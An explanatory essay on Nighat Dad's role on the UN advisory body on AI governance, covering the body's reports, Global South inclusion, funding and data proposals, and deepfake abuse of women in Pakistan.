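# Nighat Dad on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI

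## Nighat Dad's appointment and how the advisory body worked

Nighat Dad is a Pakistani lawyer and digital rights campaigner. In October 2023 she joined the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 people whom António Guterres asked to recommend how the world should govern AI. Governance here includes the treaties, regulations, technical standards and institutions through which governments and companies steer how people build and use AI. The advisory body sat for 12 months and wrote an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*.

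A few terms recur in what the body and Dad have written on the subject. "Global South" loosely refers to the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Dad usually says "global majority" instead, because most of the world's people live there. The "AI divide" is the gap between countries that have the computing power, data and skills to use AI and those that do not. "Multi-stakeholder", a common term at the UN, describes processes that include companies, academics and civil society groups alongside governments.

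### Dad's work before the UN

Dad founded the Digital Rights Foundation in 2012 and still runs it. The foundation works on online free speech, privacy, data protection and online violence against women, and much of its work is casework. Its Cyber Harassment Helpline took 159 complaints in December 2023, 90 of them from women, according to the foundation's *December 2023 Newsletter* (2023). The newsletter also reports a court victory for Dad and four colleagues, an all-women legal team who represented the journalist Asma Shirazi before the Islamabad High Court in an appeal against the complaints body of the state media watchdog. The foundation welcomed the judgment as a step towards holding people to account for disinformation about women journalists.

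She is known outside Pakistan for the same work. She received the Human Rights Tulip, a Dutch prize, in 2016 and became a TED Fellow in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nighat Dad*. She is a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews disputed content decisions on Meta's platforms.

Dad had worked on AI governance before her UN appointment. In the second half of 2021 she belonged to a 21-member expert group convened by the Paris Peace Forum, a French initiative on global governance, and Initiate, a digital rights non-profit. The group compared how the Global South and the Global North approach the governance of algorithms. The resulting report, *Beyond the North-South Fork on the Road to AI Governance* (Ajijola, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), counted more than 160 sets of AI principles in circulation, most of them from wealthy countries, with no common platform to connect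 them. It proposed an "AI constitutionalism" that would treat AI and big data as basic resources, like electricity and water, and would entitle the societies that supply the data to a fair share of the benefits.

Four recommendations followed:

- a democratic dialogue to turn human rights into concrete regulatory principles for AI;
- a global database that tracks AI legislation and its effects on rights and development;
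- measures by Global South countries to hold transnational companies accountable for their AI services;
- incentives to keep AI talent in the Global South and build research capacity there.

Ajijola and colleagues also conceded in a footnote that rights-based rules have limits in countries with weak institutions and may deal poorly with structural and collective harms. It is hard to tell how much of this was Dad's own view, because she took part in the discussions but a separate four-person writing committee drafted the text. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with the UN reports.

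### From a 2020 proposal to 39 members

Guterres first announced plans for a multi-stakeholder advisory body on AI in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020). It would advise him and the international community on AI that is trustworthy, safe and based on human rights. Its members were to be institutions: states, UN entities, interested companies, universities and civil society groups.

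Three years later the plan had changed. The United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the public call for nominations, invited individual experts to serve in a personal capacity. Governments could nominate candidates, and people could nominate themselves, until 31 August 2023. Unlike delegates from a ministry or a company, individual experts do not have to clear their positions with their organization, but they also cannot commit anyone else to anything.

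The United Nations' slides on the project, *Governing AI for Humanity*, give more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives over 2,000 nominations. The UN does not explain the difference, but some candidates may have been nominated more than once. On either count, about one in fifty was appointed.

The body also grew. An early UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a body of up to 32 experts. The terms of reference, which set the body's task and rules, provided for 38 members plus a "member Secretary". That matches the 39 people, from 33 countries, whom Guterres presented on 26 October 2023.

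The body's co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's former secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates; a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics in Rome; and academics from Beijing, Pretoria and Tokyo. It lists Dad as executive director of her foundation. Her UN biography emphasises her advocacy for including the global majority in debates on new technology and for holding online platforms accountable.

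In *How can the UN's new advisory body on AI help drive gender equality?* (Donback, 2024), Marwa Azelmat, a digital rights expert at the media organisation RNW Media, called the selection "very high level and exclusive" and said she would have looked for leaders of grassroots movements. Dad, whose foundation answers calls from people facing online harassment, was closer to that description than the ministers and executives on the body, although as a member of Meta's Oversight Board she was hardly an outsider.

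The day after the announcement, Dad told the Pakistani newspaper The News that her role was to bring a human rights perspective to the deliberations as a global expert (*Nighat Dad joins UN chief's AI advisory board*, 2023). That matches her formal position, as she represented neither the government of Pakistan nor, strictly speaking, the Digital Rights Foundation.

### An advisory mandate of 12 months

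The body's task was to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations" on the international governance of AI. It had no power to make rules or supervise anyone. Under its terms of reference, it had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect the prerogatives of national governments, regional bodies and industry. A small secretariat in the office of the UN's technology envoy supported the members, and donors funded it outside the regular UN budget.

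The advisory body's mandate never included helping member states implement governance mechanisms. Its terms of reference allowed Guterres to extend the initial one-year period, but by the UN's account the body sat for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Dad's more recent speaker biography, HumanX's *Nighat Dad*, accordingly calls her a former member. In the press release *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Digital Rights Foundation staff mistakenly wrote that the body would develop governance mechanisms for member states and then, "over the course of years", help to implement them. Dawn (2023), one of Pakistan's main English-language newspapers, repeated the claim two days later.

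In his *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year in three areas: international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways to use AI for the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that UN members have set for 2030. He also said the recommendations would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that governments were due to consider in September 2024.

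### How the members worked

The members first met online, on 27 October 2023. They then held three plenary meetings in person, in New York on 7–8 December 2023, Geneva on 11–13 March 2024 and Singapore on 28–29 May 2024. Most of the work took place between plenaries. The UN counts more than 40 working group meetings, and the members mention more than a hundred virtual discussions.

The advisory body had five working groups, which covered opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability (how different countries' rules can fit together), alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. Ten other topics cut across all five groups. Two of these, gender and "Human Rights, Democracy, Rule of Law", were close to Dad's field. The United Nations' interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, describes this structure in an annex but does not list the members of each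 group.

After the interim report came out, the body spent about five months consulting. According to the United Nations' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), this included:

- 18 "deep dives", or expert sessions on single subjects, with more than 500 participants;
- more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals;
- a survey of about 350 experts on AI risks and another of about 120 on opportunities;
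- more than 40 consultations and briefings with governments, UN entities and other groups.

The figure of 18 is slightly uncertain. An annex to the final report lists 19 dated sessions, and the UN slides give 18 in one place and 16 in another. Topics included agriculture and children, and three sessions covered peace and security. The session on gender took place on 7 May 2024, and the one on the rule of law, human rights and democracy on 24 May, four days before the Singapore plenary opened.

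Another annex lists 47 outside engagements from the year. The UN classed 15 as European, seven as North American, three as Latin American, two as African and ten as global. These labels don't always show who took part, since a dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, is listed under Europe. Still, the body complained of unequal representation while holding many of its own engagements in the regions that were already best represented.

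### The two reports

The advisory body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after the launch. It deliberately put off the question of which institutions the world needs, and first asked what principles should guide international governance and what functions that governance would require. These functions ranged from scientific assessment, which the body thought could start within a year, to monitoring and enforcement, which it expected to take more than three years.

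There are five guiding principles. In plain words, and with help from the press release United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), they come to this:

1. **Inclusion.** AI governance should be by and for the benefit of all, and people everywhere, including in the Global South, should be able to use AI tools in ways that matter to them.
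2. **Public interest.** Avoiding harm is not enough; companies that build, deploy or control AI need a broader framework of accountability, and so do those who use it further down the line.
3. **Data.** Rules for AI should develop together with rules for data, and should promote data commons, which are pools of data that many people can share.
4. **Universal and networked collaboration.** Governance should win the support of all countries, involve groups outside government and build on institutions that already exist.
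5. **International law.** The UN Charter, international human rights law and agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals should anchor the whole system.

These principles remained unchanged in the final report after the consultation, according to Global Partners Digital's analysis, *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). The organisation had supported the members' work throughout.

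The final report came out on 19 September 2024, nearly three weeks after the deadline in the terms of reference but in time for the September summit. The members diagnosed a "global governance deficit". Part of their evidence was that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. They made seven recommendations:

1. **An international scientific panel on AI:** independent experts who would report every year on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
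2. **A policy dialogue on AI governance:** a twice-yearly meeting at the UN where governments and others would compare their approaches.
3. **An AI standards exchange:** a forum to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and to find the gaps.
4. **A capacity development network:** linked training centres that would offer expertise, computing power and data.
5. **A global fund for AI:** money and donated resources to "put a floor under the AI divide".
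6. **A global AI data framework:** common definitions and standards for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. **An AI office in the UN Secretariat:** a small staff, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

The first two led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The terms of reference had expressly invited proposals for a new international agency. The members discussed possible models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, but decided for now not to recommend an agency with powers of inspection or enforcement. They thought governments might have to reconsider if, for instance, developers came close to building AI systems that nobody could control.

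### What "majority consensus" means for one member's views

Both reports carry the same statement that the text represents "a majority consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". In it, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The statement does not give a vote count or the size of the majority required.

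So a sentence in either report is evidence of what most of the 39 members could accept, but it doesn't show that Dad wrote it, argued for it or even agreed with it. If a recommendation resembles something she has said in public, that shows only that the two positions are compatible, because many other members came from the Global South or worked on human rights. If the report is weak on a subject she cares about, she may have argued for stronger language and lost, or she may have been content with the result.

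No public record shows which working group Dad joined, what she drafted or whether she dissented from any recommendation. The final report lists her as an ordinary member, not as one of the two co-chairs or the two co-rapporteurs, Marietje Schaake and Ian Bremmer. Several of her colleagues published signed articles about the report, which show what they chose to stress. The UN slides list four such articles, none by Dad.

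The closest thing to an account of her role is a short item in the Digital Rights Foundation's newsletter for December 2023. It says she worked on "a robust foundation" for the report at a meeting of the body, where Guterres spent several hours with the members. This account of her early involvement comes from her own organisation, and it doesn't identify any passage or proposal as hers. She didn't claim one after the work ended either. The Foundation's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports a television interview in which she credited the recommendations to the efforts of the whole body.

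## Global South inclusion: Dad's case and the report's proposals

Dad stated her hopes for her work on the advisory body most clearly on 27 October 2023. She told The News it was good that countries like Pakistan would take part, so that the conversation would not be "dominated by only the Global North or white people". She said people like her would be "bringing realities of our own region and countries". She seems to have meant that people who live with a technology in a particular place know things about it that outsiders miss. She was not asking for a vote for Pakistan's government.

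Dad made a different complaint in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Governance* (2022), the page that presents the expert group's work. She describes the Global South as "already behind the Global North" in developing the policies and regulations that should guide the use of AI. An invitation to a UN body does not solve that domestic problem.

Dad gave her fullest account of inclusion in a 2025 interview about EU technology law, which did not deal with the UN body. In *How activists want to bring Global Majority perspectives into EU tech policy*, Dachwitz asked her about the Global Majority House, a Brussels base that her foundation and five other groups were planning. Dad said that people from the global majority were tired of feeling like "guests: heard, but not truly included". She said they give their input, step aside and never learn what happens to it.

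She made two other points in that interview that are relevant to the UN debate. First, EU rules affect Pakistan whether or not anyone consults Pakistanis. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has strongly influenced similar laws in her region. Second, regulation that works under a strong rule of law can do damage elsewhere, because governments in her region use the language of online safety to silence dissent. Dad wants states to hold companies to account, but she also asked "who is watching the watchers?" Anyone who equates inclusion with involving more governments has to answer that question too.

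### Seven initiatives and 118 absent countries

For its final report, the advisory body tried to measure exclusion by looking at seven AI initiatives outside the UN that span more than one region. It checked which of the 193 UN member states had endorsed each one, and found that Pakistan had endorsed none.

| Initiative | Who could be a party | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | OECD members and other governments that adhere | Has not adhered |
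| G20 AI Principles (2019) | G20 members | Not a member |
| Council of Europe AI convention, drafting group (2022–2024) | Council members and some other states | Took no part |
| Global Partnership on AI, ministerial declaration (2022) | Members of the partnership | Not a member |
| G7 ministers' statement on AI (2023) | G7 members | Not a member |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments at the UK's AI safety summit | Did not endorse |
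| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Governments at the follow-up summit in South Korea | Did not endorse |

Pakistan was one of 118 absent countries, which included 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Eastern Europe had one, and the group of Western European and other states had none. Pakistan appears to have an AI sector of some size, since it made the top 60 in the 2023 AI index compiled by the media company Tortoise.

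At the other end, only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven initiatives. This is much less informative than it looks, because the sample includes a G7 statement, so no other country could have been party to all seven.

The figure of 118 is more reliable, because it counts only countries that were missing from the more open initiatives as well. However, the members left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, among them UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, the first of which passed unanimously. The 118 countries therefore had some part in AI diplomacy, but were absent from the smaller groups in which, according to the advisory body, a few governments shape the agenda, build relationships and share information.

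### What the count leaves out

A count of endorsements doesn't measure influence. China scores lower than Italy because it is outside the G7 and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement, yet Italy plainly doesn't have more influence over the future of AI. The count also leaves out the kind of power Dad described in Brussels, since the GDPR is not among the seven initiatives. It leaves out companies too, although the members themselves wrote that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone.

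The Paris Peace Forum group had started from that last point. It complained that corporations based in the Global North largely control the tools on which everyone else relies. Later researchers have linked the two problems. In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) found that both access to AI and participation in its governance are concentrated in a few countries. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe a cycle of dependency and exclusion, in which weak education, weak digital infrastructure and poor access to decision-making keep countries on the margins. Okolo is also a policy specialist at the UN's digital technology office, according to the AI Now Institute. If these researchers are right, more signatures from the Global South would improve the advisory body's chart but change little else.

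In July 2026 Pakistan became one of 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body outside the UN that China launched in Shanghai (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026). The organisation is open to any state and puts capacity building first among its priorities (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). Including it in the count would move Pakistan from zero out of seven initiatives to one out of eight. The advisory body's members warned in 2024 that their map of initiatives would probably be out of date within months. Pakistan's membership doesn't show how much say it will have in an organisation that China launched and hosts.

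More forums may not help. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, blamed the number of high-level AI events for a system that sidelines many of those countries' priorities. Its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) proposes connecting the summits with the UN's discussions. The Tech Global Institute, a policy group, told the UN in 2026 that the Global North's frameworks and priorities still dominated the debate, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. The advisory body had finished its work by then, and the complaint was nearly the same as Dad's worry of October 2023.

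### Equity and effectiveness

The advisory body gave two reasons why the gap matters. The first is equity. AI affects everyone, so more people should have a meaningful role in deciding how to govern it, especially communities left out of earlier conversations. As evidence of the imbalance, the members listed subjects that matter to some regions but are seldom on the agendas of the big initiatives: training data, computing power, capacity building, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. The equity argument holds even if wider participation slows decisions or doesn't improve them.

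The second reason, effectiveness, depends on facts about the technology. If some countries stay outside the rules, companies and governments can move risky work there, and states may compete to offer the weakest safety standards. The members added that countries with differing views may spot different threats.

Only a few countries can build the most advanced systems, so an agreement among them would cover most of the immediate danger, with or without Pakistan. The members half conceded this when they called selectivity "understandable at an early stage". Their better argument for inclusion is in a footnote. The cost of the most advanced systems keeps rising, but the cost of any given system falls, so many countries will later be able to build what only a few can build today. A ban on some use of AI would then hold only if countries everywhere accepted it and someone monitored compliance.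 Effectiveness is therefore a good reason to include everyone eventually, but the case for including everyone now has to rest mostly on equity.

### The capacity development network

Representation also takes resources. By the UN's analysis, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. Hardware is even more concentrated, with none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters in a developing country when the advisory body reported. The members treated this as a rough indicator because many such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. They also knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million renting computing power for one three-month training run.

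The members' first proposal on resources was a capacity network, ideally with one or two UN-affiliated centres in each region. The centres would teach public officials how to govern AI. Researchers and social entrepreneurs could use the centres' computers and data, test their ideas in a controlled setting, and take online courses or fellowships. The model was CERN, the European physics laboratory whose equipment many countries share, but spread across many sites. The members did not promise any country its own data centre. They wanted the network to stimulate national efforts without concentrating hardware, talent and data.

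Of the three resource proposals, this one has moved furthest. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took it up at an event during the 2025 General Assembly. The UN's technology envoy invited governments there to create centres and offered to link them in a network that could also pass on donated resources, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, a session summary from February 2026, traces the network to the advisory body's recommendations.

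The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Its members come from more than 20 countries and are mostly universities, research centres and civil society organisations, according to the internet research institute HIIG (2026), its first German member. At the ceremony, representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed a cooperation framework, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The harder test is how much computing time and data the centres will share with people outside them, because the original proposal depended on such sharing.

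HIIG joined after Germany's foreign ministry nominated it. If ministries elsewhere also choose the members, organisations that criticise their own governments may struggle to get in, which should concern anyone who shares Dad's distrust of governments as gatekeepers.

### The global fund

The second proposal was a fund to pay for the network. Governments, companies and philanthropies would give money or resources such as computing time, and a board that also included civil society and UN agencies would oversee the spending. The fund would mainly help developers in countries that lack computing power and cannot afford to buy it. The members thought a fairly modest fund could support small and medium-sized models, for example to train farmers in their own language. It could also pay for high-quality data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build. It would not guarantee access to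 the most advanced computing power, which even rich countries struggle to get.

The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated resources. That was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023, but it is large compared with what companies have given the UN before. The Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN fund for the development goals, had received $83,155 from the private sector since 2017, and nothing in 2023.

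Governments responded in the Global Digital Compact by asking for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisory body's proposal into account (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Guterres presented these options in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to lift a group of countries out of the lowest tier within two to four years. This is roughly $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, a similar range to the advisory body's estimate.

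All contributions would be voluntary. One idea was for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Guterres compared this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The comparison is a little generous to his proposal, because platforms could refuse to donate.

Pakistan might have to wait for support from the fund. The fund would begin with the two lowest tiers, which Guterres expected to consist mostly of the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, and Pakistan belongs to none of these groups. Designing the fund around the greatest need is defensible, but it might not do much for the country Dad used as her example.

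In New Delhi on 18 February 2026, Guterres was still calling for the fund, now with a target of $3 billion (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He also thanked governments for having formed the network.

### The data framework

The third proposal concerned AI training data, much of which describes only part of the world. In health care, around half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. The members wanted a UN agency, perhaps the one that drafts model trade laws, to start work on common definitions, standards for recording where data comes from, and model contracts for sharing it. They also recommended data trusts, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms set by the people who supply it. Local start-ups would get data they cannot find at home, and the people described in the data would gain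 some control over its use.

The framework would not create new data rights or determine how existing rights apply across borders, and its products would not have to be legally binding. It has received less political attention than the other two proposals. In his New Delhi speech, Guterres mentioned data only as one of the things the fund should help provide.

The Paris Peace Forum group had argued that societies that supply data are entitled to a fair share of the benefits. All three proposals stop well short of that. The advisory body offered donated help and model contracts, and left competition law to national and regional authorities. It hoped that wider access to computing power and data would reduce the dominance of a few companies, but it also invited companies to contribute to the fund and sit on its board. The members said they approached the fund "with humility", given market forces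 and geopolitical rivalry. An entitlement would be worth more to Pakistan than a donation, but someone would have to enforce it, and the advisory body had decided against recommending an agency with that kind of power.

### Whom a seat represents

Dad's seat raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. She served in a personal capacity, so nobody in Pakistan could instruct or replace her, and her appointment gave the country no diplomatic representation.

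In another sense, Dad may have been a more useful advocate than a diplomat for people whose main fear is their own government. She says freely that governments in the region use internet laws to suppress dissent, which a Pakistani official would be unlikely to tell the UN.

That still doesn't make Dad the representative of Pakistan's poorer communities. As a lawyer who runs a helpline, she can give valuable evidence of what callers go through, but she cannot agree to a compromise on their behalf because they never authorised her to. *Global Goals, Local Realities* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) proposed a partial remedy for the UN's newer AI bodies: an advisory group of people from marginalised communities, chosen through open processes. Its members would also need money to attend. Sidgel, who heads a Nepali digital rights group, needed outside support to reach the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026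 (*Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, 2026).

During the advisory body's consultations, respondents to the interim report raised this objection, challenging the members to back their support for inclusion with action and to make sure that marginalised groups were represented. The members responded by proposing a dialogue open to every government, in which companies and civil society would have part of each session, and a scientific panel balanced by region and gender. Both would allow more people to take part, but Dad's complaint in 2025 was that people who have spoken don't know whether anyone acted on what they said. The final report does little to address that complaint. Its summary of the feedback on the guiding principles sorts the comments by type of organisation, such as governments, companies and universities, so a group in Lahore that sent in a submission could not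 tell from it what the Global South had asked for.

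## Human rights and gender: Dad's case and the report's treatment

When Dad joined the advisory body, she wanted to bring in the global majority. She also wanted to raise the "real-time threats and vulnerabilities" that marginalised communities face and to examine new problems "through an intersectional lens", as she put it in the Digital Rights Foundation's press release.

An intersectional analysis, a phrase from feminist legal theory, looks at how several disadvantages combine in one person's life, instead of treating sex, class or disability one at a time. Schnidrig (2026), in *Bridging the gap*, a study for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), argues that gendered risks from AI fall disproportionately on women and girls, particularly those who are also marginalised for another reason, such as caste, disability or migration status. A remedy that works for a well-connected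 woman in Islamabad may be useless to a woman who can only get online with a relative's phone.

### What Dad has said about deepfakes

Dad's later statements on women and AI are mostly about deepfakes. In Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn* (2025), she said that "AI has lowered the barrier for abuse", because anyone with a photo and a free app can now manufacture a scandal. She argued that these tools intensify old patterns of control, blackmail and public shaming. She said her foundation's helpline was receiving steadily more reports of deepfake pornography, doctored images and voice manipulation, mostly aimed at women in public life.

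In 2026, Dad told Hassan in *Pakistan's AI trust challenge* that many victims never report the abuse because "Pakistani society is patriarchal, it won't believe the woman." If she is right, software that detects fakes will solve only part of the problem, since a woman may lose her reputation even after she proves that an image is false.

Hassan describes all 3,171 of the helpline's new cases in 2024 as AI-enabled manipulation, but Dawn, citing the foundation's annual report, gives the same number for new cases of online harassment and gender-based violence in general. Dawn's version is much more plausible because the helpline takes every kind of complaint. It is unclear how many of the cases involved deepfakes.

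Dad asked for stronger safeguards on platforms, quicker removal of synthetic media, safety policies that take gender into account, and money and recognition for helplines like hers. She called Pakistan's blocks on platforms a quick fix that violates freedom of expression and access to information, according to Arab News' *Deepfakes weaponized to target Pakistan's women leaders*. The country had blocked YouTube and TikTok in the past, and had kept X blocked since the February 2024 election.

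Her position is consistent but hard to put into practice. A fast takedown system can remove a fake sexual video within hours, but a politician can use the same system against a genuine video that is embarrassing. Someone has to tell the two apart quickly, and Dad plainly doesn't want the government alone to decide.

### The Oversight Board's decision of July 2024

Meta's Oversight Board, of which Dad is a member, dealt with the same problem while the advisory body was finishing its report. It reviewed two explicit AI images that resembled female public figures, one from India on Instagram and one from the United States on Facebook. On 25 July 2024, the Board found in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) that both posts should have come down. It overturned Meta's original decision in the Indian case and upheld Meta's decision in the American one.

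Chan (2024) reported in *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update* that Meta left the Indian image up until the Board got involved. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but the contrast is the kind of thing Dad meant when she talked about the realities of her region. Meta (2024) said it took down both images under its bullying and harassment policy, which bans "derogatory sexualized photoshops or drawings".

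The Oversight Board held that deepfake intimate images disproportionately affect women and girls, and that removal is the only effective protection. It reasoned that labeling an image as fake would not help, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing it (*New Decision Addresses Meta's Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*). In a later case about a video impersonating a woman, the Board asked Meta to strengthen protections for people who are not public figures.

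These are collective decisions and cannot be taken as Dad's own words. They do fit her call for quicker takedowns.

### Principle 5 and its limits

The advisory body's fifth guiding principle would anchor AI governance in international law. It drew the strongest support of the five in the consultations, from governments, companies, academics, engineers and civil society. The members concluded that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance, and wrote that this commitment applied to all seven recommendations.

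Principle 5 has broad support, but it refers to existing law, so a government could endorse it without accepting any new duty. Deciding who enforces that law is harder. Some respondents wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth", but the members did not propose one.

The recommendations include rights. Governments would use the policy dialogue to share practices that further "all human rights", the capacity network would train officials with the same goal, and the data framework would support "rights-based accountability" across borders. In a footnote, the members list the UN convention against discrimination towards women among the treaties that should guide the dialogue. But none of these measures gives someone who has been harmed a place to file a complaint. The members wrote that accountability and remedies for harm were mostly absent, yet the institutions they proposed would hold discussions,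 provide training and distribute funding.

### One deepfake, three questions

The members' other main idea about rights was the vulnerability-based approach. They called compiling a complete and permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too fast. Instead they suggested that policymakers ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. They sorted possible harms into four groups, covering individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. As an example, they applied the approach to children and proposed measures such as mandatory child impact assessments. They did not do the same for women, although they had held an expert session on gender.

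A case of the kind Dad describes can fill that gap. Suppose someone puts the face of a woman in Pakistan into a sexual video and sends it to people she knows.

The risk falls primarily on the woman targeted, and its severity depends on her position. Azma Bokhari, the information minister of Punjab province, found a sexualised deepfake of herself online in 2024 and took the matter to the Lahore High Court. A marketing professional whom Dawn calls Maria lost her engagement after a former boyfriend doctored old photos and sent them to her fiancé. Shukria Ismail, a journalist from the conservative district of Kurram, had even less protection. Someone set up a fake profile with her picture and a sexually explicit image, and sent obscene messages to her relatives. Dawn doesn't say that the culprit used AI. Her family stood by her but made her give up journalism, and she believes the aim was to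 drive her to suicide or provoke an "honour killing". An intersectional analysis helps explain why similar abuse led to a lawsuit, a broken engagement and the end of a career.

The members' list of harms covers this case less well than their questions do. They put deepfakes under "information integrity", next to misinformation and personalised news, which fits the harm to a public that believes a false video. But a sexualised deepfake can ruin a woman's life even if every viewer knows it is fake, so the members should also have listed it under human dignity and mental integrity.

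Such abuse is seldom confined to Pakistan. The television presenter Mona Alam says that when police arrested the first people to spread a sexual video falsely said to show her, the campaign moved to accounts in Dubai and India. Pakistani investigators can do little there, and most of the platforms that carry such material are also foreign.

Alam's video was a real recording of another woman with Alam's name attached, not a deepfake. The vulnerability-based approach starts from the people at risk, so it would have caught this case where rules on synthetic media would not apply. This is a good argument for the approach, but it also means that much of the remedy lies in ordinary policing and platform rules, outside AI governance.

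The obvious person to hold accountable is whoever made the video. A 2016 Pakistani law on online crime forbids people to share someone's pictures without permission if doing so causes harm, according to The Star's *Deepfakes weaponised to target Pakistan's women leaders* (2024). The digital rights activist Usama Khilji told Dawn that a threat to create a deepfake doesn't fall neatly under any section of the law. Enforcement is a bigger problem. According to Hassan, the Federal Investigation Agency received roughly 1,180 complaints about deepfakes and non-consensual images in 2023, which led to charges in 12 cases and convictions in seven, or about one conviction for every 170 complaints.

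Bokhari wants a stronger law and better-trained investigators. But activists accuse the government of using the same law to silence dissent, so giving the police more power may restrict the women journalists whose freedom it is meant to protect. The remaining option is action by the platforms and the companies behind the apps. Dad's remedies rely mostly on platforms, which can act faster than a court and across borders.

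In a box on AI's effects on society, the final report summarises ideas from the advisory body's consultations. The members wrote that sexualised deepfakes threaten women and girls in particular and "may be a form of gender-based violence". They mentioned rapid takedown procedures and called voluntary labelling by companies only a first step, saying that binding commitments are needed, with safeguards against censorship.

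One badly drafted sentence in that box would protect people from abusive deepfakes only if they "are not public figures". This may be meant to allow satire of politicians, but it would exclude Bokhari and Alam, and most of the deepfake victims Dad describes. The Oversight Board had ruled in favour of two female public figures less than two months before the report came out.

### The May 2024 risk survey

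The members also asked experts whom they expected AI to hurt. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries about 14 kinds of harm. Respondents rated how concerned they were that each harm would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months.

Damage to information integrity ranked highest, with 78 per cent of respondents concerned or very concerned, compared with 67 per cent for discrimination and disenfranchisement, particularly of marginalised communities. Separately, 188 people gave a meaningful answer in their own words about who was at particular risk. Of these, 46 mentioned the Global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities. Respondents also often named children, women, young people, creative workers and people whose jobs AI could automate, and a few named activists and journalists.

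The averages by gender and region are more revealing, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). "Western group" means the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

| Harm | Men | Women | Western group | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3.61 | 4.21 | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| Human rights violations | 3.49 | 4.12 | 3.70 | 3.86 |
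| Damage to information integrity | 4.02 | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 4.01 | 4.06 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 3.01 | 3.26 | 2.95 | 3.28 |

Women were more worried than men about all 14 harms, and the gap was widest on human rights violations and discrimination. The gender gap on discrimination was about three times the gap between the Western group and everyone else. Technical knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because women reported more overall concern than men among both people who train or develop AI and people who don't.

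Experts from Africa gave discrimination an average rating of 4.24 and those from Latin America and the Caribbean 4.17, but experts from Asia and the Pacific, Pakistan's region, gave it 3.74, slightly below the Western group's average. A panel with perfect regional balance but few women could therefore underrate the risk that Dad cares about most.

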